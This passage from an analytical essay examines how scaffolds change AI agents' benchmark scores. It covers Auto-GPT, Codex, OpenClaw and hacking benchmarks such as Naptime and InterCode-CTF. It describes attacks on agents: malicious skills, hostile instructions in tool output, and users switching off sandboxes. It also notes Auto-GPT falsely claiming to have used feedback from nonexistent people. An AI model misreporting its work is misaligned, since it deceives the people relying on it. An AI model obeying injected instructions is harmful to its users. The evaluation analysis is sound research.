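The formula also bears on capability overhang, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. This limit suggests that the early gains come from ability the model already has. But each round of training makes new behaviour possible for the next round to reward, so after many rounds there is no clear line between drawing out an old ability and teaching a new one.

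OpenAI trained deep research in this general way, on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it learned from this training to plan a search over many steps, backtrack and react to what it found. On GAIA it scored 74.3% on Level 1, 69.1% on Level 2 and 47.6% on Level 3, while Auto-GPT had scored 14.4%, 0.4% and 0%. If Level 2 questions take twice as many steps as Level 1 questions and errors simply compound, a score of 74.3% on Level 1 implies about 55% on Level 2. Deep research scored well above that, as one would expect of an agent that repairs its mistakes, though the step counts are rough.

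These scores don't isolate the effect of training. Deep research ran on a version of o3, a far stronger model than GPT-4, and Fulford credited its success to the combination of that model, browsing and the extra training. It also beat the best earlier entry on the GAIA leaderboard by less than four points overall. The benchmark's answers had leaked so widely that OpenAI had to block several websites during the test.

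Codex is better evidence that work moved from the prompt into training. Its model, codex-1, is a version of o3 that OpenAI trained on real programming tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the system message, the standing instructions that codex-1 receives with each task. These mostly require the model to save its finished changes properly, obey any notes that a project's programmers have left for agents, run the checks listed in those notes, and cite the terminal output when it reports test results. Auto-GPT's prompt included instructions to reflect on past decisions, criticise itself and use as few steps as possible. The Codex message has no such advice, so if codex-1 has those habits, it must have got them from training.

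The citations address a different fault, agents' false claims about their own work. Auto-GPT once claimed to have revised a tutorial using feedback from people who didn't exist. A Codex user can check the terminal log cited for a claim to see whether the agent ran the test. OpenAI built that safeguard into the product around the model rather than relying on training alone. Tobin made the same distinction, saying that if a model must never touch a certain database, the rule should go into ordinary code. Fulford added that a script is still a sensible choice for highly predictable work.

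Anthropic disclosed less about its training. It released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, described as its first reasoning model. Claude Code could search and edit a programmer's files, run tests and use other command-line tools. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that in early testing, Claude Code completed in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic planned to make tool calls more reliable, support long-running commands and improve Claude's understanding of its own capabilities. The agents of 2023 had problems in all three areas, and Karpathy had described the last one in GPT models in almost the same words. Anthropic also wanted to study how programmers used the tool so that it could improve later models, which Auto-GPT's developers could not do for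 the models they relied on.

In April 2023, Latent Space had predicted roughly the opposite. It proposed a rule that whenever somebody fine-tunes a model for a task, software engineers can write a layer on top that does the job "less efficiently but faster". It ranked ReAct above both Toolformer and a model the startup Adept had trained to take actions. The rule was right about speed, since Richards and Nakajima had working programs within weeks, but it failed for long tasks, where small errors compound.

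Nobody knows whether GPT-4 could have become a good agent with the same training. OpenAI's ordinary post-training had already helped it a great deal on METR's tasks, but nobody has published a test of GPT-4 after large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Outsiders could not have run one. In November 2023 OpenAI offered custom reinforcement learning only to selected organisations, through a programme it called "very limited (and expensive)". It was also opening experimental access to simpler fine-tuning of GPT-4, but warned that early gains were smaller than for GPT-3.5. The text that went into the model was almost the only thing the hobbyists could change.

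### What became of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Auto-GPT changed from mainly a single agent into a platform for language model agents. METR, formerly ARC Evals, therefore used a release from August 2023, before the change, in its comparison of scaffolds. Richards's company could no longer expect one general loop to stand out, because any programmer could assemble the same parts from OpenAI's services.

BabyAGI stayed a personal experiment. Nakajima was still rebuilding it in October 2024, when the media company Every interviewed him about agents that write their own tools. Every's *Transcript of 'Building AI That Builds Itself'* (2024) covers a demonstration of a newer agent, Ditto, building the game Snake. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* calls BabyAGI "more of an educational sandbox" than a tool for serious use. Few of the many people who learned how agents work from BabyAGI went on to depend on it.

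### OpenClaw and Moltbook

A second hobbyist agent became famous in January 2026, about a year after companies began selling trained agents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It was called Clawdbot for most of January, then Moltbot for three days, and finally OpenClaw.

OpenClaw is a free program that lets people give an AI agent orders from a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. A component called the gateway runs on the user's computer. As *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the gateway receives the message, adds the chat history, the tools the agent may use and any "skills" (add-ons that users can write and share), and sends everything to a language model. The default agent can then write code and run programs on the computer. The design resembles Auto-GPT's, but the model's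 maker has now trained it to work in such a loop, and the model has access to the user's private conversations.

On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are allowed to post and people can only read. Willison (2026) called it "the most interesting place on the internet right now". Latent Space had predicted "AI social networks" in April 2023, and by 2026 there were enough agents to fill one. Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, because owners could always tell their agents what to write, and at first the site could not check whether a poster was an agent at all.

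OpenClaw's best-documented failures concern security:

- It would accept an address contained in a web link and connect to it without asking the user. An attacker only had to get someone to click the link, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), which also reports that risks of this kind led to actual breaches.
- A malicious skill could intercept a harmless request and return whatever the attacker wanted. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit of agent skills in which about 26% of those contributed by the community had security flaws.
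- Even legitimate skills sometimes exposed passwords and access keys.
- Users could switch off important protections, including the check on where a plugin came from and the sandbox that limits what a program can reach.

OpenAI had warned developers in June 2023 that text returned by a tool could contain hostile instructions, and advised them to have their applications ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenClaw's main attraction was convenience, and an assistant that asks before every action is much less convenient.

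AI companies responded quickly this time. On 15 February 2026, less than twelve weeks after OpenClaw's first release, OpenAI hired its developer, Peter Steinberger, to work on OpenAI's products (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. Meta now owns Moltbook.

OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger is firmer evidence of influence than anything from 2023. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* also reports that companies' private agents often borrow from open-source projects like OpenClaw, or start as direct copies. But OpenAI was already building agents. It had released Operator, an agent that acts on websites, by early February 2025, and it added an agent with a visual browser to ChatGPT that July, four months before OpenClaw existed. The dates support, at most, the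 claim that OpenClaw made personal agents a more urgent project.

OpenClaw probably revealed little new ability, since its models could already write code, run commands and use websites in products their makers sold. Demonstrating hidden ability would require giving the same model the same tasks in OpenClaw and in one of those products, and finding that it did better in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's popularity instead revealed how much access people would give an agent that was useful enough. This matters for safety in a different way from an elicitation gap, because an evaluator can accurately measure how well a model writes emails and runs code in a sealed test environment and still learn little about what will happen once users connect their real inboxes and install skills written by strangers.

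## Cases where later scaffolds beat published evaluations

Since 2024, several projects have reported scores far above earlier evaluations on the same benchmark. People who think evaluators routinely underestimate models tend to cite the same few projects. A case would fully support their view if the developer's own pre-release tests produced the low score, someone outside the company produced the high one, and both used the same model, tasks, number of attempts and budget. None of the well-known cases meets all of these conditions, but some are still good evidence of unused ability.

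### SWE-agent

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. A model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. In the original set-up, a search program picked out the files that looked most relevant, and the model had to write its fix in a single reply. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put the same model in a loop with an interface designed for it, and it solved 12.47%.

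The interface resembled a stripped-down code editor. It showed 100 lines of a file at a time, returned at most 50 search results, rejected edits that broke the code's syntax, and shortened old output to a single line. A test on 300 of the problems separates the effect of the interface from the effect of the loop:

| GPT-4 Turbo with | Solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, after a search program chose the files | 2.67% | $0.13 |
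| A loop and an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| A loop and the SWE-agent interface | 18.00% | $1.67 |

More than half of the gain came from having a loop, which ARC Evals and Auto-GPT's users already had in early 2023. The interface added the other seven percentage points for little extra money. A badly designed tool could also lower the score. The model scored 15.7% with no special search tool, but 12.0% with one that showed results one at a time, because it often stepped through every result.

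This comparison is cleaner than most because both scores come from one attempt at each of the same problems, and Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tuned their interface on separate development problems. However, the agent cost about 12 times as much per solved problem. The 1.31% score was a simple baseline for a new benchmark, and nobody had offered it as an estimate of GPT-4 Turbo's limits. Jimenez was also the first author of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The case is evidence that first baselines go out of date quickly, not that a safety evaluator missed something.

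### Project Naptime

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, released in 2024, includes tests of whether a model can find and trigger memory errors in small programs. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But the test gave the model a whole source file, required a single answer with no written reasoning, and didn't let the model run anything.

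Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason, read the code piece by piece, run Python, use a debugger and have its answers checked automatically. They reported that scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow tests and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption tests. Their tables show much stronger evidence for the first gain than for the second.

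GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the buffer overflow test in Meta's paper and 2% when Glazunov and Brand repeated it. With their Naptime scaffold, it scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. Extra attempts can't explain the improvement, because 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, all from partial credit. Barnett and Thiergart took their cybersecurity example from these results.

The 24% on memory corruption is not GPT-4 Turbo's score. Meta's paper gave that model 16%. Glazunov and Brand also made two changes to the tests, which they describe openly:

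- They added software that detects memory errors more reliably. This alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt, from 16% to 32%.
- They found that many of the test programs had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, and ran everything again without it.

On the corrected tests, with the error detector in both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 26% with Meta's prompt and 32% with Naptime on a single attempt. With 20 attempts, it scored 32% and 55% respectively. The headline gain of 52 points therefore shrinks to 23 points when both set-ups allow 20 attempts, and to six when both allow one.

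Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflow, where the model scored 21% with the scaffold and 19% without it, given 20 attempts. Smaller models had trouble using so many tools, and their scores also suffered because the prompt never mentioned that the task was to exploit a flaw. As a result, the team that had corrected Meta's weak elicitation initially under-elicited Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from its own company, Google. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised that model's score from 26% to 72% with 20 attempts.

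Neither score came from the company that made GPT-4 Turbo. Meta and Google were both testing an OpenAI model that was already on sale.

### InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at high-school level. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, solved 95% of the challenges they attempted using what they called simple, well-known methods. They compared this with earlier results of 40% from the benchmark's creators, 29% from Google DeepMind and 72% from EnIGMA, a more elaborate scaffold. They concluded that earlier studies had not reached the full extent of what models could do.

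Google DeepMind's 29% is the most interesting of these results for safety, because it comes from a developer's own tests for dangerous abilities. But the jump from 29% to 95% is not evidence of what DeepMind missed in its own model, because the two results come from different models. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0. Turtayev and colleagues did not try Gemini and instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the reasoning model o1-preview to write plans.

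The sets of challenges also differed. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed, and solved 81 of the remaining 85. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100. Its score on the same 85 would be 85% if it solved none of the excluded 15, and 67% if it solved all of them. So the lead over EnIGMA on those 85 challenges was between 10 and 28 points.

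Attempts are the third difference. The 95% counts a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This matters less than one might expect, as the results for the starting scaffold show. With that scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the challenges on one attempt and 50% on ten. If every challenge had the same 30% chance on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

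The real figure was far lower because some challenges were harder for the agent than others. Both numbers would fit if the agent had a 60% chance on half of the challenges and no chance on the rest, which gives an average of 30% on one attempt and almost exactly 50% on ten. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, rising only from 47% to 62%. More attempts with the original scaffold would probably have helped little, so something else must have made the other challenges solvable.

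When GPT-4o replaced o1-preview as the planner, so that the scaffold used only GPT-4o, the final scaffold still solved 79 of the 85 challenges with five attempts at each. The starting scaffold had solved 43 with the same model and ten attempts. The final scaffold also allowed 30 turns per attempt, up from 10, but limiting it to 10 turns, with o1-preview planning again, reduced the number solved by only four. These results are much better evidence of unused ability than the comparison with DeepMind.

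Turtayev and colleagues improved the scaffold through mundane changes. The original had shown the model only its last five steps and cut every output to 500 characters. They gave the model the full history and longer outputs, installed the programs it kept trying to use, enforced a valid reply format, and had it write a thought before each action. When they undid changes one at a time, each reversal lowered the number of challenges solved by between two and eight. An evaluator could easily overlook several faults of that size because none of them alone causes a large drop.

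Two doubts remain about the 92% for GPT-4o alone. Turtayev and colleagues developed their agent over several weeks on the same challenges they used for the final score, so it might do worse on new ones. Some of the answers may also have been in the model's training data. The researchers suspected this when an agent submitted the flag from one challenge as its answer to another, and they tested it by asking an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, but seven of those took only one or two turns, which suggested that they were easy. Removing all nine would barely change the headline result, since 72 of 76 is still 95%, but the test can't detect a model that has memorized how to solve a challenge but not its flag. The researchers thought OpenAI's training data had probably included part of the benchmark.

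### Two hacking competitions

New challenges largely avoid the problem of leaked answers. In March 2025 Palisade and the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve the same 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that four of the seven agents solved 19:

- CAI, from a security company that had spent about 500 hours developing it;
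- an agent by one individual, James Lucassen, who spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Anthropic's Claude Code;
- Claude Code itself, which Palisade used off the shelf with a prompt for this kind of contest;
- an entry from a team at a leading AI company.

The organisers expected AI to solve about half of the challenges they had chosen, based on earlier trials of the agent that had scored 95% on InterCode-CTF. That agent solved 14 of them. Petrov and Volkov see the result as a reason to pay outsiders to look for abilities that evaluators have missed.

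Four agents all missed just one challenge out of 20, so their scores were too close to the maximum to show whether 17 hours of work is as good as 500. A larger contest the following week had 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 of them, Palisade's Claude Code agent five, and the former InterCode champion two. About two thirds of the 62 required contact with an outside machine, which Palisade's scaffold couldn't handle. Lucassen did not enter. The 500 hours may have produced an agent that can handle a wider range of tasks, though two entrants are too few to be sure.

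Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, go further, using their results to accuse AI companies of playing down what their models can do. The contest can't support this accusation, because no company had published a score on these challenges and the company that entered a team matched the best outsiders.

More recent security cases are more alarming but harder to audit. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can't predict every way people will use their models, and cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, so this is partly an admission about their own industry. The example is strong evidence that capable attackers build scaffolds, but it includes no score to compare with Anthropic's tests, so we can't tell from it whether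 those tests had underestimated the model.

### ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is unrelated to ARC Evals. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% on the first version of ARC-AGI with GPT-4o. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and the scaffold chose among them using the example pairs. Greenblatt's post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes about six days of work, much of it on worked examples and better ways to show the model grids as text. The 50% in the title is the score on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $40,000. Six months later Jeremy Berman scored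 53.6% for $2,900 with another scaffold that generates and tests programs.

These results show that GPT-4o could often write a correct program among thousands of wrong ones. That is useful only when the scaffold can identify the correct program, as it could here.

The best-known result on the second version came from the company Poetiq, whose system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% in late 2025. The system used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one puzzle using feedback. The best model without such a scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle in ARC Prize's verified results. Goemans and colleagues cite Poetiq as evidence that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release. But the two scores come from different companies' models, so the 16-point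 difference reflects the models as well as the scaffold.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the rules on scaffolds

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player never receives instructions or a goal and has to discover both by acting. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

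$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right).$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns only 25% for a level it completes. A low total can therefore mean that the agent failed levels or that it used more actions than a person to complete them.

ARC Prize has two leaderboards, and their scores are not comparable because they use different games and different scaffolds. At launch, every leading model scored below 1% on one of them. By July, people had posted scores of up to 100% on the other, the community leaderboard.

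For the verified leaderboard, ARC Prize runs the models itself on "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. Its standard scaffold is the same for every model and offers no tools beyond the game's own controls. Anyone can submit to the community leaderboard by testing their own scaffold on 25 public games and reporting their own ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize will occasionally verify an exceptional entry if all its code is open, a run costs no more than $10,000, and its scores on the public and semi-private games are within 15 percentage points of each other.

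ARC Prize has a good reason to distrust custom scaffolds. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a scaffold made for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize has also posted its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% by building as much human intelligence as possible into the scaffold. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives an extreme example from ALFWorld, a game of household chores. An automated search for a better scaffold produced a program with a built-in table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The program chose every action by fixed rules and never called the model, so its score came entirely from the scaffold.

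A minimal scaffold has the opposite problem, as OpenAI pointed out in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low performance to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

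In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with the standard scaffold and with OpenAI's features for handling context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, for about $19,000. With the model's reasoning effort set to low, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

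This is the best-controlled case here, because one evaluator used the same model and the same unpublished games in both runs. The higher-scoring run also cost less, though both exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy. The developer knew how to use its model in this case, whereas usually an outsider finds what the developer overlooked. The outside evaluator had deliberately chosen a weaker scaffold to treat all companies alike, which is reasonable for ranking models but poor for judging the most that a model can do.

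Outsiders got further than OpenAI on the public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol as a programming agent that could write and run Python while it played. The best version finished every level and scored about 99%, compared with 38.3% for OpenAI's two settings. But OpenAI wasn't trying for the highest score, and its version had no programming tools. Rodionov warns that the games were public before the model came out, and that the results don't extend to unseen games.

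*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games with a fairly simple addition to an ordinary programming agent. The scaffold saved every move and its result in a log that the agent could search with code. Across three models, the log raised scores by 16 to 21 points. Without the log, the agent must have scored above 20% with Opus 4.6, so much of the improvement over the launch scores came from standard programming tools or from the change of games.

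These scores are hard to compare because the agents were allowed different numbers of actions. Fox and colleagues allowed 500 actions per game and cut off rival agents' published runs at the same point. Under that limit, an earlier agent by Rodionov scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. A later one, allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, scored 74.8% with the same model. The two agents also differ in other ways, but the higher limit probably explains some of the gap.

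News coverage often ignored such differences. After GPT-6 Astra's release, its 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if only the model had changed. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself. Vendors make similar comparisons. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents compares its own score for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 25 games, with an official 30.16% and concludes that much intelligence goes unused without a scaffold. The official leaderboard, however, uses the semi-private games. ARC Prize expects scores on those to be higher than on the public games, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was lower, so there is no simple way to correct for the difference.

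### The audit

The table applies the same questions to each comparison. "Outsider" means someone who doesn't work for the company that made the model.

| Case | Scores | Low score from a developer's pre-release test? | High score from an outsider? | Same model? | Same tasks? | Same attempts and budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 1.31% to 12.47% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One attempt each, but 12 times the cost |
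| Naptime, buffer overflow | 5% to 100% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: one attempt against ten |
| Naptime, memory corruption | 24% to 76% | No | Yes | No | Altered | No: one attempt against twenty |
| InterCode-CTF, against DeepMind | 29% to 95% | A developer's test, published after release | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o only | 50% to 92% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer attempts, but more turns in each |
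| 2025 hacking contest | About 50% expected, 95% achieved | No, a forecast | Yes, and one AI company's team | No | No | No |
| Greenblatt, ARC-AGI-1 | Earlier entries to 43% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No: 2,048 programs per puzzle |
| Poetiq, ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% to 54% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings | 13.3% to 38.3% | No | No, the developer | Yes | Yes | The higher score used less output |
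| GPT-5.6 Sol, Rodionov's agent | 38.3% to about 99% | A developer's test, after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: programming tools and long runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% to 99.9% | No | Yes, using the developer's features | Yes | Yes | The higher score cost less |
| Opus 5, Strands Agents | 30.16% to 99.95% | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in the third column. The low scores come mostly from academic baselines, from one company testing another's model, or from a leaderboard with deliberately plain rules. This doesn't mean that developers' pre-release tests were accurate. Outsiders can rerun a test only if its tasks are public, so they often can't check the evaluations that matter most for release decisions.

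The rows where the model and tasks match still support the narrower claim that each of these models had a published score far below what it could do with ordinary tools, a better record of its past steps, or permission to reason in writing. To avoid underestimating a model, an evaluator could start with the scaffold its developer uses.

### What striking cases hide

People rarely write papers about failing to improve a score, so nobody knows how often outsiders have tried to beat an evaluator's result and failed. Thomas Broadley's rerun of ARC Evals' tasks, which found only one extra success, is an exception, and it is much less famous than Naptime.

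The famous cases also start from unusually weak baselines. Glazunov and Brand chose Meta's benchmark because its format seemed unrealistically hard. It allowed no reasoning, which left a lot of room for improvement. Low baselines also make ratios look impressive. SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than nine, but the model still failed on seven problems out of eight. An agent that went from 50% to 61% would have gained about as many points but seemed much less impressive.

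Luck adds something when many teams compete and only the best result becomes known. Suppose that 100 teams enter a benchmark of 85 independent tasks, and that every team's agent has exactly a 50% chance on each. The standard deviation of a team's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{85}} \approx 5.4 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The best of 100 such scores will typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations, or nearly 14 points, above the average, even if the winner is no better than the rest. Luck on this scale could account for a ten-point lead over EnIGMA, the smallest the figures allow, but it can't explain the 42-point gain for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF.

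ARC Prize's community leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 lists weak scaffolds alongside strong ones, so it may indicate what unreported failures look like elsewhere. Excluding ARC Prize's own demonstration, six scaffolds posted between March and July 2026 scored above 60%, while others scored 12.3%, 19.8% and 20.5%. One of the weakest, an adaptation of the popular hobbyist agent OpenClaw with added memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2% when ARC Prize tried it in May. That run cost $2,912, about the same as the $2,986 for the entry that reached 100% in July.

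## How much the scaffold matters when the model is held fixed

The famous cases can't show how much a new scaffold usually adds. A better test is to run one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and report every score. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Some found no detectable difference, while others found gaps of nearly 30 percentage points.

### METR's loops against the companies' own products

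METR usually measures time horizons with its own general scaffolds. Some readers suspected that this understated what models could do, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR compared the two kinds of scaffold on its suite of mostly software tasks. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in a METR scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals, then runs only the highest-rated one.

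Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is an imaginary repeat of the evaluation on a slightly different set of tasks. The evaluator makes one by drawing at random from the real results, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates both time horizons. If $H_b$ and $H'_b$ are the two horizons in sample $b$, the share over $B$ samples is

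$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[H_b > H'_b],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the first scaffold is ahead and 0 otherwise.

A share of 50.7% means the data favour neither scaffold. The 14.5% leans towards Triframe, but by the usual standard the difference would be significant only if the share were below 2.5% or above 97.5%. The share also doesn't measure how large a difference is. With few enough tasks, even two scaffolds of quite different quality could get similar scores. METR's result is therefore good evidence against a huge advantage for the companies' products, but a moderate one remains possible.

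METR gave several reasons why the products might do better than this:

- They might need more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million in a further run, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.
- OpenAI had a separate model, GPT-5-Codex, that might work better in Codex. METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.
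- METR's adaptations of both products were rough. Prompts that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have helped moderately.
- People mostly use these products interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help to a user who didn't exist.

Auto-GPT's users would have recognized some of the failures. In several runs of one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its limited queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

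The comparison may also have slightly favoured METR's scaffolds, because METR's preliminary measurements suggested that it had used the better of its two for each model. But its earlier trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had found no major improvement either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now lists both products among the scaffolds METR may choose from after trying a new model on a small set of practice tasks.

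### Larger gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI found much more variation on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model. These figures are evidently percentage points, and they are the largest differences Epoch AI found, so a typical change of scaffold would matter less.

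In an earlier review of the benchmark, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) write that "scaffolds matter as much as models" and support this with three pairs of scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1 model in Agentless, but the same model scored 33% in Epoch AI's own scaffold.

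Much of the gap of nearly 25 points for R1 seems to come from a poor match between model and tools. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly, which ended the attempt. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores then improved significantly, so the old set-up had held models back. Because Epoch AI made all three changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

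The benchmark's public leaderboard has even larger gaps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different scaffolds. The worst solved 168 of the 500 problems and the best solved 317, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Among all models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 15.6 points.

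Different teams submitted these entries at different times and with varying effort. One company submitted a scaffold of the same name with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and then 314 problems, presumably because it had improved the scaffold in between. Liu and colleagues estimated separate effects for 10 scaffolds and 7 models from 20 combinations. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. However, this calculation fits 16 adjustable numbers to 20 scores, so it would match almost any data closely. The leaderboard shows that a bad or unfinished scaffold can waste much of a model's ability, but not how much a good team gains by switching to another good scaffold.

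### Five models on GAIA

GAIA, the test of general assistants on which Auto-GPT did badly, allows a comparison outside programming. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it started. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

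The largest gap was 28 points, on Level 2, where Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6 points on the same questions and 4 on Level 1.

Three features of the experiment weaken the 28-point result:

- A fault in Anthropic's programming interface stopped many of the Opus runs, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28 points leave those runs out. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true figure is probably between the two, since some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded.
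- The ReAct loop had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds used a search service and a text editor.
- Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan may add less when the model already reasons at length before acting.

The difference in tools could explain much of the gap. The two elaborate scaffolds organise the work differently but use the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus by almost the same amount. But both begin with a plan, so planning could be the cause instead. Telling the two explanations apart would require rerunning the ReAct loop with the other scaffolds' tools.

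The ReAct loop also made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt on Level 2, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the one that planned everything first. When a tool call failed partway through, agents in the ReAct loop still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% in the other two.

### The regression on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

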